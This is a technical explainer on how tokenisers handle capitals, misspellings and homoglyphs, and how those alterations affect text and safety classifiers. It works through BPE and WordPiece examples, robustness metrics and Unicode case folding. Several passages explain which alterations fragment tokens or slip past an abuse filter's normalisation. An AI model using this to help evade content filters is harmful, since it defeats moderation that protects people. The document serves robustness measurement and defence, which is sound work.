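# Case sensitivity in tokenisers and the robustness of text classifiers to altered capitals and spelling

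## How text becomes tokens, and what a classifier does with them

A tokeniser converts raw text into a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words, characters or bytes that a language model receives as numbered units. A cased (case-sensitive) tokeniser keeps capitals, so "Apple" and "apple" can get different tokens, while an uncased (case-insensitive) tokeniser lowercases the text first, so every capitalisation of a word gets the same tokens. The choice matters for text classifiers, which assign labels such as "spam" or "harmful" to messages, because people vary their capitals and spelling, some out of habit and some to get past a filter.

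The Unicode standard gives every character its own number, so capital "A" (65) and small "a" (97) are as separate as "A" and "%". Software treats them as one letter only if a programmer supplies a table that matches capitals to small letters. A language model has no such table, and nothing in its input marks the two as related. The Cyrillic "а" (1072) is a third character, although it looks exactly like the Latin one on most screens. Such look-alikes are usually called homoglyphs.

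### From text to token numbers

Most tokenisers work through the same stages, which Hugging Face's *The tokenization pipeline* describes for users of the company's open-source software. One example is BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues built at Google as a base on which others could train classifiers (*BERT*, 2018). The notes that accompany its code, *Smaller BERT Models* (2020), show what happens to the string "John Johanson's," in the uncased version of its tokeniser.

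Normalisation, the first stage, rewrites the text into a standard form, for instance by removing surplus spaces, stripping accents or lowercasing. Here it produces "john johanson's,". How much the text changes depends on the settings. In Hugging Face's *Normalization and pre-tokenization*, a normaliser that only strips accents turns "Héllò hôw are ü?" into "Hello how are u?", whereas uncased BERT's normaliser produces "hello how are u?". Developers can also omit this stage, as Google did for the multilingual cased BERT it released in November 2018.

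Next, the tokeniser splits the text into word-like units, a stage called pre-tokenisation. BERT splits at spaces and around punctuation, which gives "john", "johanson", an apostrophe, "s" and a comma. No token can cross these boundaries, so a tokeniser that splits at spaces can never hold "New York" as a single token, however often the phrase occurs. This stage affects a model's results, although developers tend to treat it as a detail. In *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025) trained a separate BERT model for each of a range of tokenisers and found that the rules for splitting text into words affected the results more than the size of the vocabulary or the texts used to build it.

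The tokeniser then represents each word with one or more entries from its vocabulary, a fixed list learned beforehand from a large body of text. Common words usually have their own entries, so "John" stays whole, while rarer words are split into parts called subwords. "Johanson" becomes "johan" and "##son", where the hash signs show that the piece continues a word. The main families of tokeniser differ in how they choose the subwords in their vocabularies.

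Byte-pair encoding (BPE) starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. It splits a new word by applying the same merges. WordPiece, which BERT uses, also builds its vocabulary by merging, but favours pairs whose parts rarely appear apart from each other. It splits a new word by taking the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, then repeating this on the remainder. Unigram instead starts with a large vocabulary and discards the entries that contribute least. It splits a word in the way that its stored scores make most probable. Character and byte models don't use learned subwords and process the text one character or byte at a time.

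The resulting vocabularies vary widely in size. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained fourteen language models that differ only in their tokenisers, with vocabularies ranging from 259 entries for a byte-level tokeniser to more than 256,000. The contents of a learned vocabulary depend on the text used to build it. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a tokeniser built from web pages full of the typing error "teh" may well store it as one token. A tokeniser built from carefully edited prose probably will not. The same applies to unusual capitals if the tokeniser preserves case.

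Finally, the tokeniser replaces each token with its position in the vocabulary and adds markers for the beginning and end of the text. In one of Hugging Face's examples, "Hello, y'all! How are you 😁 ?" becomes a list of thirteen numbers that starts 1, 27253, 16, 93. The 1 is the opening marker, 27253 stands for "Hello" and 16 for the comma. The emoji gets 0, the number this tokeniser assigns to anything its vocabulary cannot represent, so the emoji is missing when the software converts the list back into text. Many newer tokenisers avoid this loss by keeping all 256 possible bytes in the vocabulary as a fallback, so they can represent any character, though sometimes only as several tokens.

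### From token numbers to a label

Each token's number serves only to identify a row in a large table. The row holds a vector, a list of numbers that the model adjusts during training. In the smaller of the two original BERT models, a vector has 768 numbers and the vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so the table holds about 23 million values. If "Apple" and "apple" have separate entries, the model starts with two unrelated rows.

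Training can make the rows for different tokens more similar. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT by selecting 15% of the tokens in each passage, hiding most of them, and having the model predict the originals from the surrounding words. Tokens that appear in similar surroundings tend to end up with similar vectors, so a cased model can learn the connection between a word at the start of a sentence and the same word in the middle of one. But it learns this connection separately for each token, from examples, and there are few examples of a form that rarely occurs in the training text.

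BERT adds two vectors to each token's own vector, one for the token's position in the text and one for which half of a paired input it belongs to. The sums pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the smaller model, which update every token's vector using all the others. To classify a text, the developer takes the final vector of the opening marker, which Devlin and colleagues call C, and multiplies it by a table of weights W with one row per label. The formula is softmax(CWᵀ). The multiplication gives one number per label. Softmax raises the constant e to the power of each number and divides each result by their total, so the scores are positive and add up to 1.

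Suppose there are two labels, and the number for "harmful" is 1.0 higher than the number for "acceptable". The score for "harmful" is then 0.73. A system that blocks messages at a threshold of 0.5 would block this one, while a system with a threshold of 0.8 would let it through. If somebody changes a few capitals, the tokens change too, and the lead might shrink from 1.0 to 0.3. The score would fall to 0.57, and the system with the 0.5 threshold would still block the message. If "harmful" instead fell 0.2 behind, the score would be 0.45 and the message would get through. An alteration can therefore change the score a lot without changing the decision, and even a small change in the score can reverse the decision if the original score was close to the threshold.

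### Cased and uncased BERT

Google released BERT in cased and uncased versions. The uncased models lowercase the text and strip its accents, while the cased models keep capitals and accents. According to Hugging Face's model descriptions, *BERT base model (cased)* and *BERT base model (uncased)*, the cased model distinguishes "english" from "English" and the uncased model does not.

The cased and uncased versions of BERT are separately trained models, each with its own vocabulary, so developers cannot freely change the lowercasing setting afterwards. Hugging Face advises anyone who alters a tokeniser's normalisation to retrain it, and Google tells users of the cased models to make sure that the accompanying scripts do not lowercase the input. The uncased version is much more popular. Hugging Face's *BERT release*, a list of the original models, shows 67.7 million downloads for the smaller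 uncased English model and 4.39 million for its cased counterpart.

Google's notes recommend the uncased models unless the task needs capitals, such as recognising names. The scores in the same notes only modestly support this advice. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the larger uncased model reached 86.05% accuracy and the larger cased model 86.09%. On a question-answering test, the cased model was half a point ahead. In a later pair of models, trained with a revised way of hiding words, the uncased version was 0.6 points ahead on the sentence test. So the choice made little difference to these two tasks on unaltered text, and such scores are a poor guide to the effect of altered capitals.

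### Safety classifiers and their two errors

A safety classifier is a model that labels text as harmful or acceptable so that a system can block harmful text or send it for review. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) presents a classifier of the same name for Polish text, built on a cased relative of BERT with 124 million parameters. The classifier scores each text in five categories: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. A text can fall into several categories at once, so each has its own score and threshold, either a standard 0.5 or a value that the developers tune on labelled examples.

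Such a classifier can miss harmful text or block harmless text. For a given set of scores, a lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones. Górski and colleagues tested Baszta on 520 Polish prompts that were written to be difficult, 97% of which were labelled "crime". When they chose thresholds to suit that collection, the classifier flagged every safe text as crime. The test could hardly reveal this fault, because the collection contained almost no safe text. They calculated that a program that labelled every input "crime" and gave no other label would score 0.910 out of 1 on micro F1, a common measure of accuracy that combines the share of real cases caught with the share of flags that are right. New thresholds, fitted on a set that included 1,741 safe texts, made the classifier usable, but it then caught fewer of the difficult prompts.

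A figure for robustness to altered text means little without the rate of wrongly blocked text. A filter that blocks everything is perfectly robust to changes in capitals, because its decision never changes.

### Measuring robustness

Researchers test robustness by running a classifier on a set of texts, altering the texts without changing their meaning, and running it again. They may change only the capitalisation, or they may change the spelling by adding, removing, swapping or replacing characters, such as by substituting a homoglyph for a letter.

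Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered texts that the classifier labels correctly. The accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus accuracy on the altered texts. The flip rate is the share of all predictions that change, whether from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The attack success rate is the share of originally correct predictions that change after the text is deliberately altered.

In an invented set of 100 messages, each either harmful or acceptable, the classifier labels 90 correctly. After the messages are altered, it mislabels 18 of those 90 and happens to label 4 of the other 10 correctly.

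| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90 of 100 | 90% |
| Accuracy on altered text | 90 − 18 + 4, of 100 | 76% |
| Accuracy drop | 90 − 76 | 14 percentage points |
| Flip rate | 18 + 4, of 100 | 22% |
| Attack success rate | 18 of 90 | 20% |

The drop in accuracy is the smallest of the three robustness figures because the classifier gets some texts right only after they are altered, which offsets some of the new errors. Some researchers also divide the drop by clean accuracy, which here would turn 14 points into 15.6%, so comparing papers requires knowing which version each one uses. Attack success rates also depend on the test method. If a tester can try many alterations of each text and counts a success whenever one of them works, the rate will be higher than for a single fixed alteration, even with the same classifier.

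None of these figures separates harmful messages that are missed from harmless ones that are wrongly flagged. Suppose that 40 of the 100 messages are harmful and the classifier at first catches 36 of them. Suppose also that 16 of the 18 new mistakes are harmful messages that now get through, and that only one of the four lucky corrections is a harmful message newly caught. The classifier then catches 21 of the 40, so its detection rate falls from 90% to 52.5%, while its accuracy falls by only 14 points. For anyone running a filter, the most useful figures are usually the detection rate and the share of harmless messages correctly let through.

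Whether a classifier should ignore a change in capitals or spelling depends on its task. Wegmann and colleagues separate tasks in which the label should not depend on spelling, such as judging whether two questions ask the same thing, from tasks in which spelling is evidence, such as deciding whether two texts have the same author. Safety classification is mostly the first kind, since a threat remains a threat however it is capitalised, although capitals can carry some meaning. If two strings produce the same sequence of tokens, the classifier performs the same calculation on both and returns the same score. If the tokens differ, a person may still read the strings as the same message, but whether the classifier does depends on what it has learned.

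## How altered capitals and spellings change the tokens

A tokeniser's vocabulary mostly holds the usual forms of common words. If a capital or a letter changes, the usual entry no longer matches, and the tokeniser builds the word from other, generally shorter entries. Researchers call this fragmentation. How many pieces a word splits into depends on which letters change and which pieces the vocabulary contains.

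### Byte-pair encoding by hand

Suppose a BPE tokeniser has learned six merges from lower-case text. It applies them to the characters of a word in the order it learned them. The table shows this process for four strings. A dash means that there was nothing for the merge to join.

| Merge | running | RUNNING | RuNning | runing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | r u n n i n g | R U N N I N G | R u N n i n g | r u n i n g |
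| 1. i + n | r u n n in g | – | R u N n in g | r u n in g |
| 2. in + g | r u n n ing | – | R u N n ing | r u n ing |
| 3. r + u | ru n n ing | – | – | ru n ing |
| 4. ru + n | run n ing | – | – | run ing |
| 5. run + n | runn ing | – | – | – |
| 6. runn + ing | running | – | – | – |
| Tokens | 1 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

"RUNNING" stays in seven pieces because all six merges join only lowercase letters. In "RuNning" the ending is still lowercase, so the first two merges produce "ing", but the letters before it stay separate. The misspelling "runing" still becomes only two tokens, "run" and "ing", both useful parts of the original word.

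The number of tokens also depends on where the change occurs. "Running", with its capital at the start, also gives five tokens (R, u, n, n, ing), because merges 4 to 6 all build on "ru". "runninG", with its capital at the end, gives three (runn, in, G). A real vocabulary would normally contain "Running" as a single entry, but less common forms break up like this.

If the tokeniser lowercased its input first, "RUNNING" and "RuNning" would both become "running", which is a single token. Lowercasing would not change "runing", which has no capitals. It would only partly help "RUNING", which has both kinds of change and would go from six tokens to two.

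### The same strings under WordPiece and Unigram

Given the same pieces, WordPiece splits "runing" into "run", the longest match at the start of the word, and "##ing". It splits "RuNning" into "R", "##u", "##N", "##n" and "##ing", and "RUNNING" again into seven single letters.

Unigram stores a probability p for each vocabulary entry and scores a split into pieces x₁ to xₘ by multiplying them:

P(x₁, …, xₘ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(xₘ)

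Unigram then uses the split with the highest score. Suppose the stored probability is 1 in 1,000 for "run" and for each lowercase letter, 1 in 100 for "ing", and 1 in 10,000 for "ru". For "runing", Unigram would choose "run" and "ing", which scores 1 in 100,000, over "ru", "n" and "ing", which scores 1 in a billion. Each extra token multiplies the score by another number below 1, so Unigram tends to favour splits with few tokens, and a common word such as "running" normally stays whole. "RUNNING" has only one possible split, into seven letters. For "RuNning", the best available split is again the one with five tokens.

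Given the same pieces, the three algorithms split all four strings the same way, but their splits can differ when the vocabulary grows. Suppose it also contains "runi", from words such as "runic". WordPiece now matches "runi" at the start of "runing", because it is longer than "run", and must split the rest into "##n" and "##g". BPE still produces "run" and "ing" if it learned the merge that forms "runi" last, because by then it has already merged the "i" into "ing". Unigram also keeps "run" and "ing", because the three-piece split scores lower. WordPiece never revises a match, so a misspelling can make it split a word in an unhelpful place even when the vocabulary contains better pieces.

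### Characters missing from the vocabulary

These examples assume that the vocabulary contains every character in the words. When a character is missing, BERT's version of WordPiece replaces the whole word with one unknown token, so a single unfamiliar character can remove a familiar word from the model's input. Unigram usually loses only that character and keeps the pieces around it.

The vocabulary of uncased BERT has no capital letters apart from those in special tokens such as [CLS], so if a developer switches off the lowercasing step, "Running" becomes an unknown token.

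Tokenisers that fall back on bytes can encode any character. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, the Cyrillic "а" consists of the two bytes 208 and 176. If it replaces the Latin "a" in "apple", a byte-based tokeniser produces those two bytes as tokens, or a single token if its vocabulary has an entry for the letter, and then splits "pple" into tokens from its vocabulary. The model receives the whole string, but not the token for "apple".

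Many tokenisers separate digits from letters before they apply any merges. Wegmann and colleagues point out that a spelling such as "2day" can therefore never become a single token, however often people write it.

### Splits in real tokenisers

Real vocabularies are built from text with many capitals, so they handle common capitalised forms better than the six-merge example does. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) lists how tokenisers split two words in four capitalisations. The table shows the splits for Meta's Llama 3, two generations of Google's Gemma, and Mistral, with a dot between tokens.

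| String | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| running | running | running | running | running |
| Running | Running | Running | Running | Running |
| RUNNING | RUN · NING | RUNNING | RUN · NING | R · UN · NING |
| RuNnInG | Ru · N · n · In · G | Ru · N · n · In · G | Ru · N · n · In · G | Ru · N · n · In · G |
| unbelievably | un · belie · vably | un · bel · iev · ably | un · bel · iev · ably | un · bel · iev · ably |
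| Unbelievably | Un · belie · vably | Un · bel · iev · ably | Un · bel · iev · ably | Un · bel · iev · ably |
| UNBELIEVABLY | UN · BEL · IE · V · AB · LY | UN · BEL · IEV · AB · LY | UN · BEL · IE · V · AB · LY | UN · B · EL · I · EV · AB · LY |
| UnBeLiEvAbLy | Un · Be · Li · Ev · Ab · Ly | Un · Be · Li · Ev · Ab · Ly | Un · Be · Li · Ev · Ab · Ly | Un · Be · Li · Ev · Ab · L · y |

Capitalising the first letter of a long word changes few of its tokens. "Unbelievably" and "unbelievably" differ only in their first token, and the later tokens, such as "belie" and "vably", are the same in both. The all-capital form, "UNBELIEVABLY", shares no token with the lower-case form in any of the four tokenisers. All four split the alternating-capital form "RuNnInG" into the same five tokens, none of which occurs in the split of "running" or "Running".

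The splits also depend on how each vocabulary was built. Gemma 2 has an entry for "RUNNING" and Gemma 3 does not, although both come from Google. *UniCase* (Powalski and Stanisławek, 2020) gives a more extreme example from RoBERTa, a model closely based on BERT. RoBERTa's tokeniser keeps "acknowledgement" whole, but splits "Acknowledgement" into three tokens and "ACKNOWLEDGEMENT" into six. However, "other", "Other" and "OTHER" each have their own entry, presumably because all three are common.

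Some words split into more tokens in lower case than when capitalised. The blog post *Tokenizer decasing* gives an example from multilingual-e5, a model that converts text in many languages into vectors for tasks such as search. Its tokeniser has an entry for "Amsterdam" but splits "amsterdam" into "am", "ster" and "dam". People usually capitalise city names, so the vocabulary contains the capitalised form. Lowercasing text before passing it to a cased tokeniser can therefore cause fragmentation as well as remove it.

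Altering capitals increases the token count of a whole text by less than the single words would suggest. Dillitzer and colleagues altered the capitals in prompts averaging 202 tokens for Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-7B. All capitals increased the count by 7.7%, and a capital at the start of every word increased it by 1.9%, while lowercasing left it almost unchanged. Alternating capitals in the text around the answer increased it by 21% to 23%, depending on how the answer itself was capitalised. One likely reason the increase is small for all-capital text is that short, frequent words such as "THE" often have their own entries in the tokeniser's vocabulary.

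### Rules that cut words at a capital

Some tokenisers also split words at certain capitals during pre-tokenisation. OpenAI's o200k, introduced with GPT-4o, starts a new piece wherever a capital follows a lowercase letter, so it divides "RuNnInG" into "Ru", "Nn", "In" and "G". It doesn't split where a lowercase letter follows a capital, so "RUNning" stays in one piece at this stage.

The rule suits computer code, where programmers often join words as in "camelCase". It also means that "iPhone" can never be a single entry in the vocabulary. OpenAI's older cl100k tokeniser, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use, lacks this rule and keeps any unbroken run of letters together. The source code of *tiktoken 3.5.0*, a third-party library for the programming language Rust, also uses the cl100k pattern for Llama 3, and uses a version for Qwen2 that differs only in how it handles digits. It uses the o200k pattern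 for o200k_harmony, the tokeniser of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss.

Some current tokenisers have a rule against merges across mixed capitals and others don't, but the difference may not matter much for heavily altered words. Dillitzer and colleagues list identical splits for gpt-oss, which has the rule, and Llama 3, which lacks it, on all eight strings in the table. Mixed capitals are so rare in ordinary text that a tokeniser hardly ever learns a merge across them, even without a rule forbidding it.

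Powalski and Stanisławek designed a tokeniser that can split a word where lowercase changes to uppercase or uppercase to lowercase. It could split "RoBERTa" into "Ro", "BERT" and "a", whereas the o200k rule would keep "BERTa" together.

### Learning the same word more than once

Even when a word stays a single token, changing its capitals can replace that token with another, whose vector the model has learned separately. Land and Meister (2026) point out in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* that this divides the training examples for one word between several vocabulary entries. The rarer form of a common word can get as little training as a word that is rare in every form.

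Spaces create duplicate entries too, because most subword tokenisers attach a space to the word that follows it. The same word can therefore have one entry for use after a space and another for use after a bracket. With three usual capitalisations, a word can have up to six forms. Land and Meister examined the 10,000 most frequent English words and found that cl100k stores 3,784 of them whole, in an average of 4.2 forms each, and 771 in all six forms. The space can also change how a word splits. For example, cl100k has an entry for "together" after a space, but without the space it uses "to" and "gether". Removing a space or inserting a punctuation mark can therefore change a word's tokens even when its letters stay the same.

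Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, measured how much this division affects learning by giving every entry in a 16,000-entry vocabulary an exact copy. For each token in the training text, they chose one of the two versions at random. A small language model trained on the result needed about 17% more data to reach the same quality as a model trained on the original tokens.

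Duplicating tokens made the model worse at predicting text, but far less so than if it had completely failed to connect the copies. The ordinary model had a perplexity of 21.9 and the model with duplicates 22.7, where lower means better prediction. An ordinary model trained on half the data scored 25.3, although it had seen each token about as often as the model with duplicates had seen each copy. Some of what the model with duplicates learned about one copy therefore clearly carried over to the other.

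In the same experiment, Schäfer and colleagues trained the model further on a set of language-understanding tasks, using only one copy of each token, and tested it on the other. Accuracy was 71% with either copy. A classifier may therefore recognise a form that never appeared in its labelled examples, provided its earlier, general training has already connected the two forms.

Unusual capitalisations are much less likely to meet that condition. The artificial copies were equally frequent and appeared in the same contexts, but their vectors were still less similar when the token was rare. Duplication also hurt predictions most for rare tokens. Real pairs such as "now" and "Now" had an average similarity of around 0.4, compared with 0.8 for the artificial copies, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Part of this gap reflects differences in use, since "Now" often starts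 a sentence. Merging entries that differed only in capitals raised perplexity slightly, from 21.50 to 21.87. Most of the experiments used English text and models with about 100 million parameters, so the effects may differ for larger models or other languages.

Changing a token can affect the model even when the number of tokens stays the same. Dillitzer and colleagues measured attention, the weights that determine how much each token contributes when a layer updates the others. In a subset of sentences that were not split into more tokens, alternating capitals raised the attention on the altered words by 2.35 percentage points. The paper also describes the tokens' ID numbers in this subset as unchanged, which cannot be right, because identical inputs would produce identical attention. Presumably only the number of tokens stayed constant. Alternating capitals often lowered accuracy despite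 the increased attention.

### How many forms a vocabulary would need

Many entries in tokeniser vocabularies differ from another entry only in capitals. Schäfer and colleagues calculated that merging these entries would shrink the vocabulary by 24% for GPT-4, 23% for Claude 2.1, 31% for Llama 2, 32% for Mistral 7B and 20% for Gemma 7B. Land and Meister counted both members of each pair, which gives higher figures. In an English BPE vocabulary of 34,685 entries that they built from web pages, 37.4% of entries had a counterpart of this kind. The figure was 30.3% for German and 17.4% for Russian, but only 3.5% for Korean, whose own script has no capitals.

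*Tokenizer decasing* counts every vocabulary entry that contains a capital, even if it has no lower-case counterpart. Such entries make up about 12% of the vocabulary in multilingual-e5 and about 25% in ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type as BERT.

Each letter of a word can be either a capital or a small letter, so a word of n letters has 2ⁿ capitalisations. "Running" has 2⁷, or 128, and "unbelievably" has 2¹², or 4,096. A typical vocabulary contains at most three of the 128 forms of "running" ("running", "Running" and "RUNNING"). The other 125 are too rare in ordinary text to have their own entries, so the tokeniser has to build them from smaller pieces.

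The pieces of a fragmented word are often common tokens. "In" and "G" occur often in English text, so the model has well-trained vectors for them, but it learned them from other uses. To recognise "RuNnInG", its later layers have to combine five tokens that have little to do with running. Powalski and Stanisławek suggest that fragmentation and the scarcity of all-capital training text together explain why RoBERTa performs poorly on text in capitals, but their experiment did not separate the two causes.

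A word also has many possible misspellings, even counting only those with a single error. With an alphabet of 26 lowercase letters, one can delete a letter from a word of n letters in n ways, swap neighbouring letters in n − 1 ways, replace a letter in 25n ways and insert one in 26(n + 1) ways. The total is 53n + 25, or 396 for "running", including some duplicates. Each additional letter adds only 53 to this total, but doubles the number of capitalisations. However, lowercasing reduces all 128 capitalisations of "running" to one string and leaves these misspellings unchanged.

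Some misspellings are common enough that tokenisers still split them into useful pieces. Wegmann and colleagues give the example of "doin", which a tokeniser may split into "do" and "in" even though it stores "doing" as a single token. The model then has to work out the meaning from the two pieces. Altıntaş and colleagues observed that tokenisers with many whole-word entries tend to be more vulnerable to typing errors such as "doctro" for "doctor", because one error turns a familiar token into unfamiliar pieces. Tokenisers that normally use smaller pieces split the correct and incorrect spellings more consistently.

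### Leftover tokens

A misspelling can also produce tokens that were very rare in the model's training data. BPE creates some tokens only as steps towards longer ones. In the example at the start of this section, "runn" exists so that the sixth merge can produce "running". Once that merge exists, ordinary text almost never yields "runn" as a final token, but the misspelling "runnin" splits into "runn" and "in".

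In *LiteToken*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for such leftovers in six real tokenisers. In Qwen's, they found " includ" and " delet" (each with a leading space), which are steps towards words such as "include" and "delete". To identify leftovers, they counted how often each token appears on its own (F₁) and how often it is merged into a longer token (F₂) in a large collection of English web pages. The ratio F₁ / (F₁ + F₂) is low for a leftover. For example, a token that appears 10 times on its own and 990 times inside longer tokens has a ratio of 0.01.

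A low ratio alone would also pick out useful parts of words, such as the prefix "re", so the researchers also measured the entropy of each token's neighbours. This entropy is low when the same few neighbours account for most of the token's occurrences. Many different pieces follow "re", whereas one of a handful of endings nearly always follows "includ". The researchers classed a token as a leftover only if its ratio was low and the entropy of its neighbours was low on at least one side.

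By this method, the share of leftovers in the English vocabulary was 4.1% for BLOOM, 5.1% for Qwen, 6.5% for DeepSeek-V3, 8.0% for OpenAI's o200k, 8.1% for Llama 3 and 10.4% for Gemma 3. The differences between models are hard to interpret because the researchers used different thresholds for different types of tokeniser. They also give the threshold for Qwen's ratio as 0.15 in one place and 0.25 in another. The results still suggest that leftovers are common in current vocabularies.

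LiteToken removes these entries without retraining the model. When the original tokeniser produces one of them, LiteToken splits it into its parts and then merges again without the removed tokens. For example, the original tokeniser splits "corruptions" into "cor" and "ruptions", while the revised one splits it into "corruption" and "s".

To test misspellings, Sun and colleagues altered 10,000 questions so that each one produced a leftover token. In one example, an extra "s" turned "assembly" into "asssembly", which splits into "ass" and the rare piece "sembly". Some alterations used unusual punctuation instead. The researchers then asked two Qwen3 models the altered questions and scored each answer by F1, which here measures how much its words overlap with those of the correct answer.

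| Model | F1 on altered questions | Drop from unaltered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 79.66 | 1.78 |
| Qwen3-8B with LiteToken | 80.16 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.12 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-32B with LiteToken | 83.30 | 0.29 |

Only part of the reduction in the drops comes from better scores on the altered questions, where LiteToken gained 0.50 points with the smaller model and 0.18 with the larger one. The rest of the improvement in the right-hand column comes from a slightly lower score on the unaltered questions. The original drops were small too, even though the researchers had chosen alterations that would produce leftover tokens. A single leftover token seems to hinder models of this size only slightly when the rest of the question is intact. The experiment did not test small classifiers on short messages, which offer less context to compensate.

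## What lowercasing makes identical, and what it loses

Researchers usually have to measure robustness to altered capitals, but for a classifier with an uncased tokeniser it follows from a two-line proof.

Write lower(x) for the lowercased form of a text x. Suppose the classifier's score depends only on that form, so that f(x) = g(lower(x)), where g stands for everything that happens after lowercasing. If y differs from x only in its capitals, then:

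1. lower(y) = lower(x)
2. f(y) = g(lower(y)) = g(lower(x)) = f(x)

The first line is the definition of a case-only change, and Dillitzer and colleagues define their alterations by the same equation, applied to each letter. The second line holds for any g, including a badly trained one. For case-only changes, the flip rate and the attack success rate are therefore exactly 0, even if a tester tries all 4,096 capitalisations of "unbelievably". The equal scores may still be wrong, since a classifier that misses a threat in lower case also misses it in every other capitalisation.

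The guarantee covers a whole system only if every part of it uses the lowercased text. If a case-sensitive word list screens messages first, or the classifier also takes the share of capital letters as an input, changing the capitals can still change the result.

The guarantee does not cover spelling changes, added spaces or homoglyphs. "Appel", "ap ple" and "аpple" with a Cyrillic first letter remain different from "apple" after lowercasing, so the first line of the proof fails and the scores can differ by any amount. Changing the capitals as well has no further effect on the score, so "RuNiNg" always gets the same score as "runing".

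### Letters that do not lowercase neatly

With some letters, lowercasing does not make a word and its all-capitals form identical. Germans usually write "Straße" ("street") in capitals as "STRASSE". Lowercasing turns "Straße" into "straße" but "STRASSE" into "strasse". UnicodeFYI's *Case Folding* uses this pair to introduce case folding, a conversion meant only for comparing strings. Full case folding turns ß into "ss", so both words become "strasse".

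GitHub's *Don't stop early* (2026), an engineering post about the company's code search, explains that lowercasing is meant for display and can depend on the language and on a letter's position. The Greek capital Σ, for example, becomes ς at the end of a word and σ elsewhere. A program that lowercases each character separately always produces σ, so a word in capitals that ends in Σ does not match its normal lower-case spelling. Case folding avoids the problem by turning both small forms into σ.

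Another kind, simple case folding, replaces each character with exactly one other and so leaves ß unchanged. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, considers it unsuitable for the web (*Character Model for the World Wide Web*, July 2026 draft), but GitHub uses it to stay consistent with other common search tools.

Hugging Face's BERT tokeniser uses Python's ordinary lowercasing function, which keeps ß, so an uncased BERT model receives "STRASSE" and "Straße" as different words. Full case folding would turn both into "strasse", but a model trained on lowercased German would then receive "strasse" where it had learned "straße".

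Turkish causes more trouble, because it has two letters where English has one "i". The dotted i has the capital İ, and the dotless ı has the capital I. Default lowercasing and default case folding both turn every I into i, so "KISA", the capitals of "kısa" ("short"), becomes "kisa". This error can matter in an abuse filter, because "SIK", the capitals of "sık" ("often"), becomes "sik", a vulgar word. Turkish rules would correct both examples but would turn the English "IN" into "ın". A system for both languages has to identify the language first, or treat the two letters as one and accept that some words will become identical.

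The capital İ causes a different problem. Default lowercasing turns it into two characters, an ordinary i and a separate combining dot. Ünal, Aygün and Gerek (2023) appear to describe this fault in *Comparison of Pre-trained Language Models for Turkish Address Parsing*. When they trained models to label the parts of Turkish addresses, a special character next to the "i" disrupted tokenisation until they converted the letter themselves. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026), which presents a classifier for AI-written Turkish news, gives the dotted and dotless letters as a reason for using a cased BERT model. A cased model avoids the faulty conversion but loses the guarantee that text differing only in capitals is treated identically.

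### Styled letters and the order of the steps

Unicode contains many styled copies of the Latin alphabet, such as the full-width letters of East Asian typesetting and the bold letters of mathematics. Lowercasing turns a full-width capital into a full-width small letter but leaves a mathematical bold capital unchanged, because Unicode defines no lowercase mapping for it. Turning either into a plain letter takes a further step, compatibility normalisation, usually in the form NFKC.

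The order of the two steps matters, as the word "BAN" shows:

| Input | Lowercase only | Lowercase, then NFKC | NFKC, then lowercase |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAN | ban | ban | ban |
| ＢＡＮ (full-width) | ｂａｎ | ban | ban |
| 𝐁𝐀𝐍 (mathematical bold) | 𝐁𝐀𝐍 | BAN | ban |
| BАN (Cyrillic А) | bаn | bаn | bаn |

If lowercasing comes first, NFKC can then produce new capitals, which an uncased vocabulary has no entries for. Normalising first works for these examples, but folding can produce sequences that need normalising again, so W3C requires programs that compare strings in this way to fold and normalise twice. The Cyrillic letter in the last row survives every combination of steps because NFKC merges characters that Unicode records as variants of each other, not look-alikes from different alphabets.

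Compatibility normalisation can also change a text's meaning. It removes superscripts, so "10²" becomes "102", and in an example from W3C, "8½" becomes "81/2". *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish language model, rejects NFKC because it would corrupt code and mathematics. The model uses NFC instead, a milder form that merges only different encodings of the same character.

In *Morpheus* (2026), a paper on another Turkish tokeniser, the BPE and Unigram tokenisers in the comparison reproduced 98.7% of 5,000 lines of raw text exactly. The failures came from NFKC, shortened runs of spaces and dropped invisible characters, not from how the algorithms split words. Such losses matter less for a safety classifier, which never has to reproduce its input, than for a model that writes code.

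### Accent stripping

Uncased BERT's tokeniser also removes accents, a separate protection that people easily credit to lowercasing. After lowercasing a word, it applies NFD, a form of normalisation that separates "é" into a plain "e" and a combining accent. It then deletes every character in Unicode's category of non-spacing marks, which includes the accents. "Thréat" therefore becomes "threat", whereas lowercasing alone would produce "thréat".

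The same argument applies to accent marks. If f(x) = g(strip(lower(x))), where strip removes the marks, any two texts that are identical after lowercasing and stripping get the same score. Stripping leaves letters such as "ø" and "ł" unchanged, because Unicode does not divide them into a plain letter and a mark.

In Hugging Face's code, accent stripping follows the lowercasing setting by default. TensorFlow's *text.FastBertNormalizer* has a single switch for lowercasing, NFD and accent stripping. An experiment that compares cased with uncased BERT therefore changes both lowercasing and accent stripping. If the altered texts contain added accents, the uncased model's advantage on them comes from accent stripping.

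Stripping accents also has the useful side effect of removing the stray dot that lowercasing leaves behind for the Turkish İ, so "İstanbul" and "istanbul" become the same word. It doesn't make "KISA" match "kısa", because the dotless ı has no mark to remove.

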